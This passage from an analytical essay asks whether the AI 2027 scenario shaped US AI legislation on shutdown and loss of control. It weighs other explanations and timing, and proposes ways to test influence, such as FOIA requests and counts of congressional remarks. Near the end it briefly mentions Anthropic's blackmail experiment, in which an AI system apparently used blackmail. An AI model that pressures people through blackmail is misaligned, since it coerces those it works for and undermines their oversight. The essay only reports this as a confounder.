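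The same evidence supports other explanations at least as well. Legislators wrote a shutdown requirement into SB 1047 in 2024 without the scenario's help. According to Transformer, the belief that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give its owner a lasting advantage had already spread through Washington policy circles under Biden. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* made a version of that argument in 2024. Members of Congress also heard from voters, and in one exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56 percent said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their choice.

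The timing also fits the theory poorly. If AI 2027 had made these ideas respectable, bills about them should have started to multiply in 2025. Krishnamoorthi's announcement and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill came that year, but most of the others came in the four months after OpenAI's disclosure. A supporter could correctly reply that new ideas need time and an occasion, but that makes the theory very hard to refute.

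A dated memo or early draft citing the scenario would confirm influence that is now only a guess, as would an aide's on-the-record statement that a tabletop exercise led to a particular clause. The scenario's authors know which offices sent staff to their exercises, and with their help a researcher could check whether members from those offices raised loss of control or automated research sooner than similar colleagues did. A month-by-month count of such remarks in Congress would show whether they increased after April 2025 or only after July 2026. The count would have to account for Anthropic's blackmail experiment, which appeared within weeks of the scenario.

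Outsiders can request executive branch documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The nonprofit Protect Democracy is already suing under the act to obtain the administration's voluntary AI security framework. The act doesn't cover Congress, so researchers there would have to rely on people willing to talk. They could begin by asking who wrote the Kill Switch Act's definition of loss of control, and what that person had been reading.
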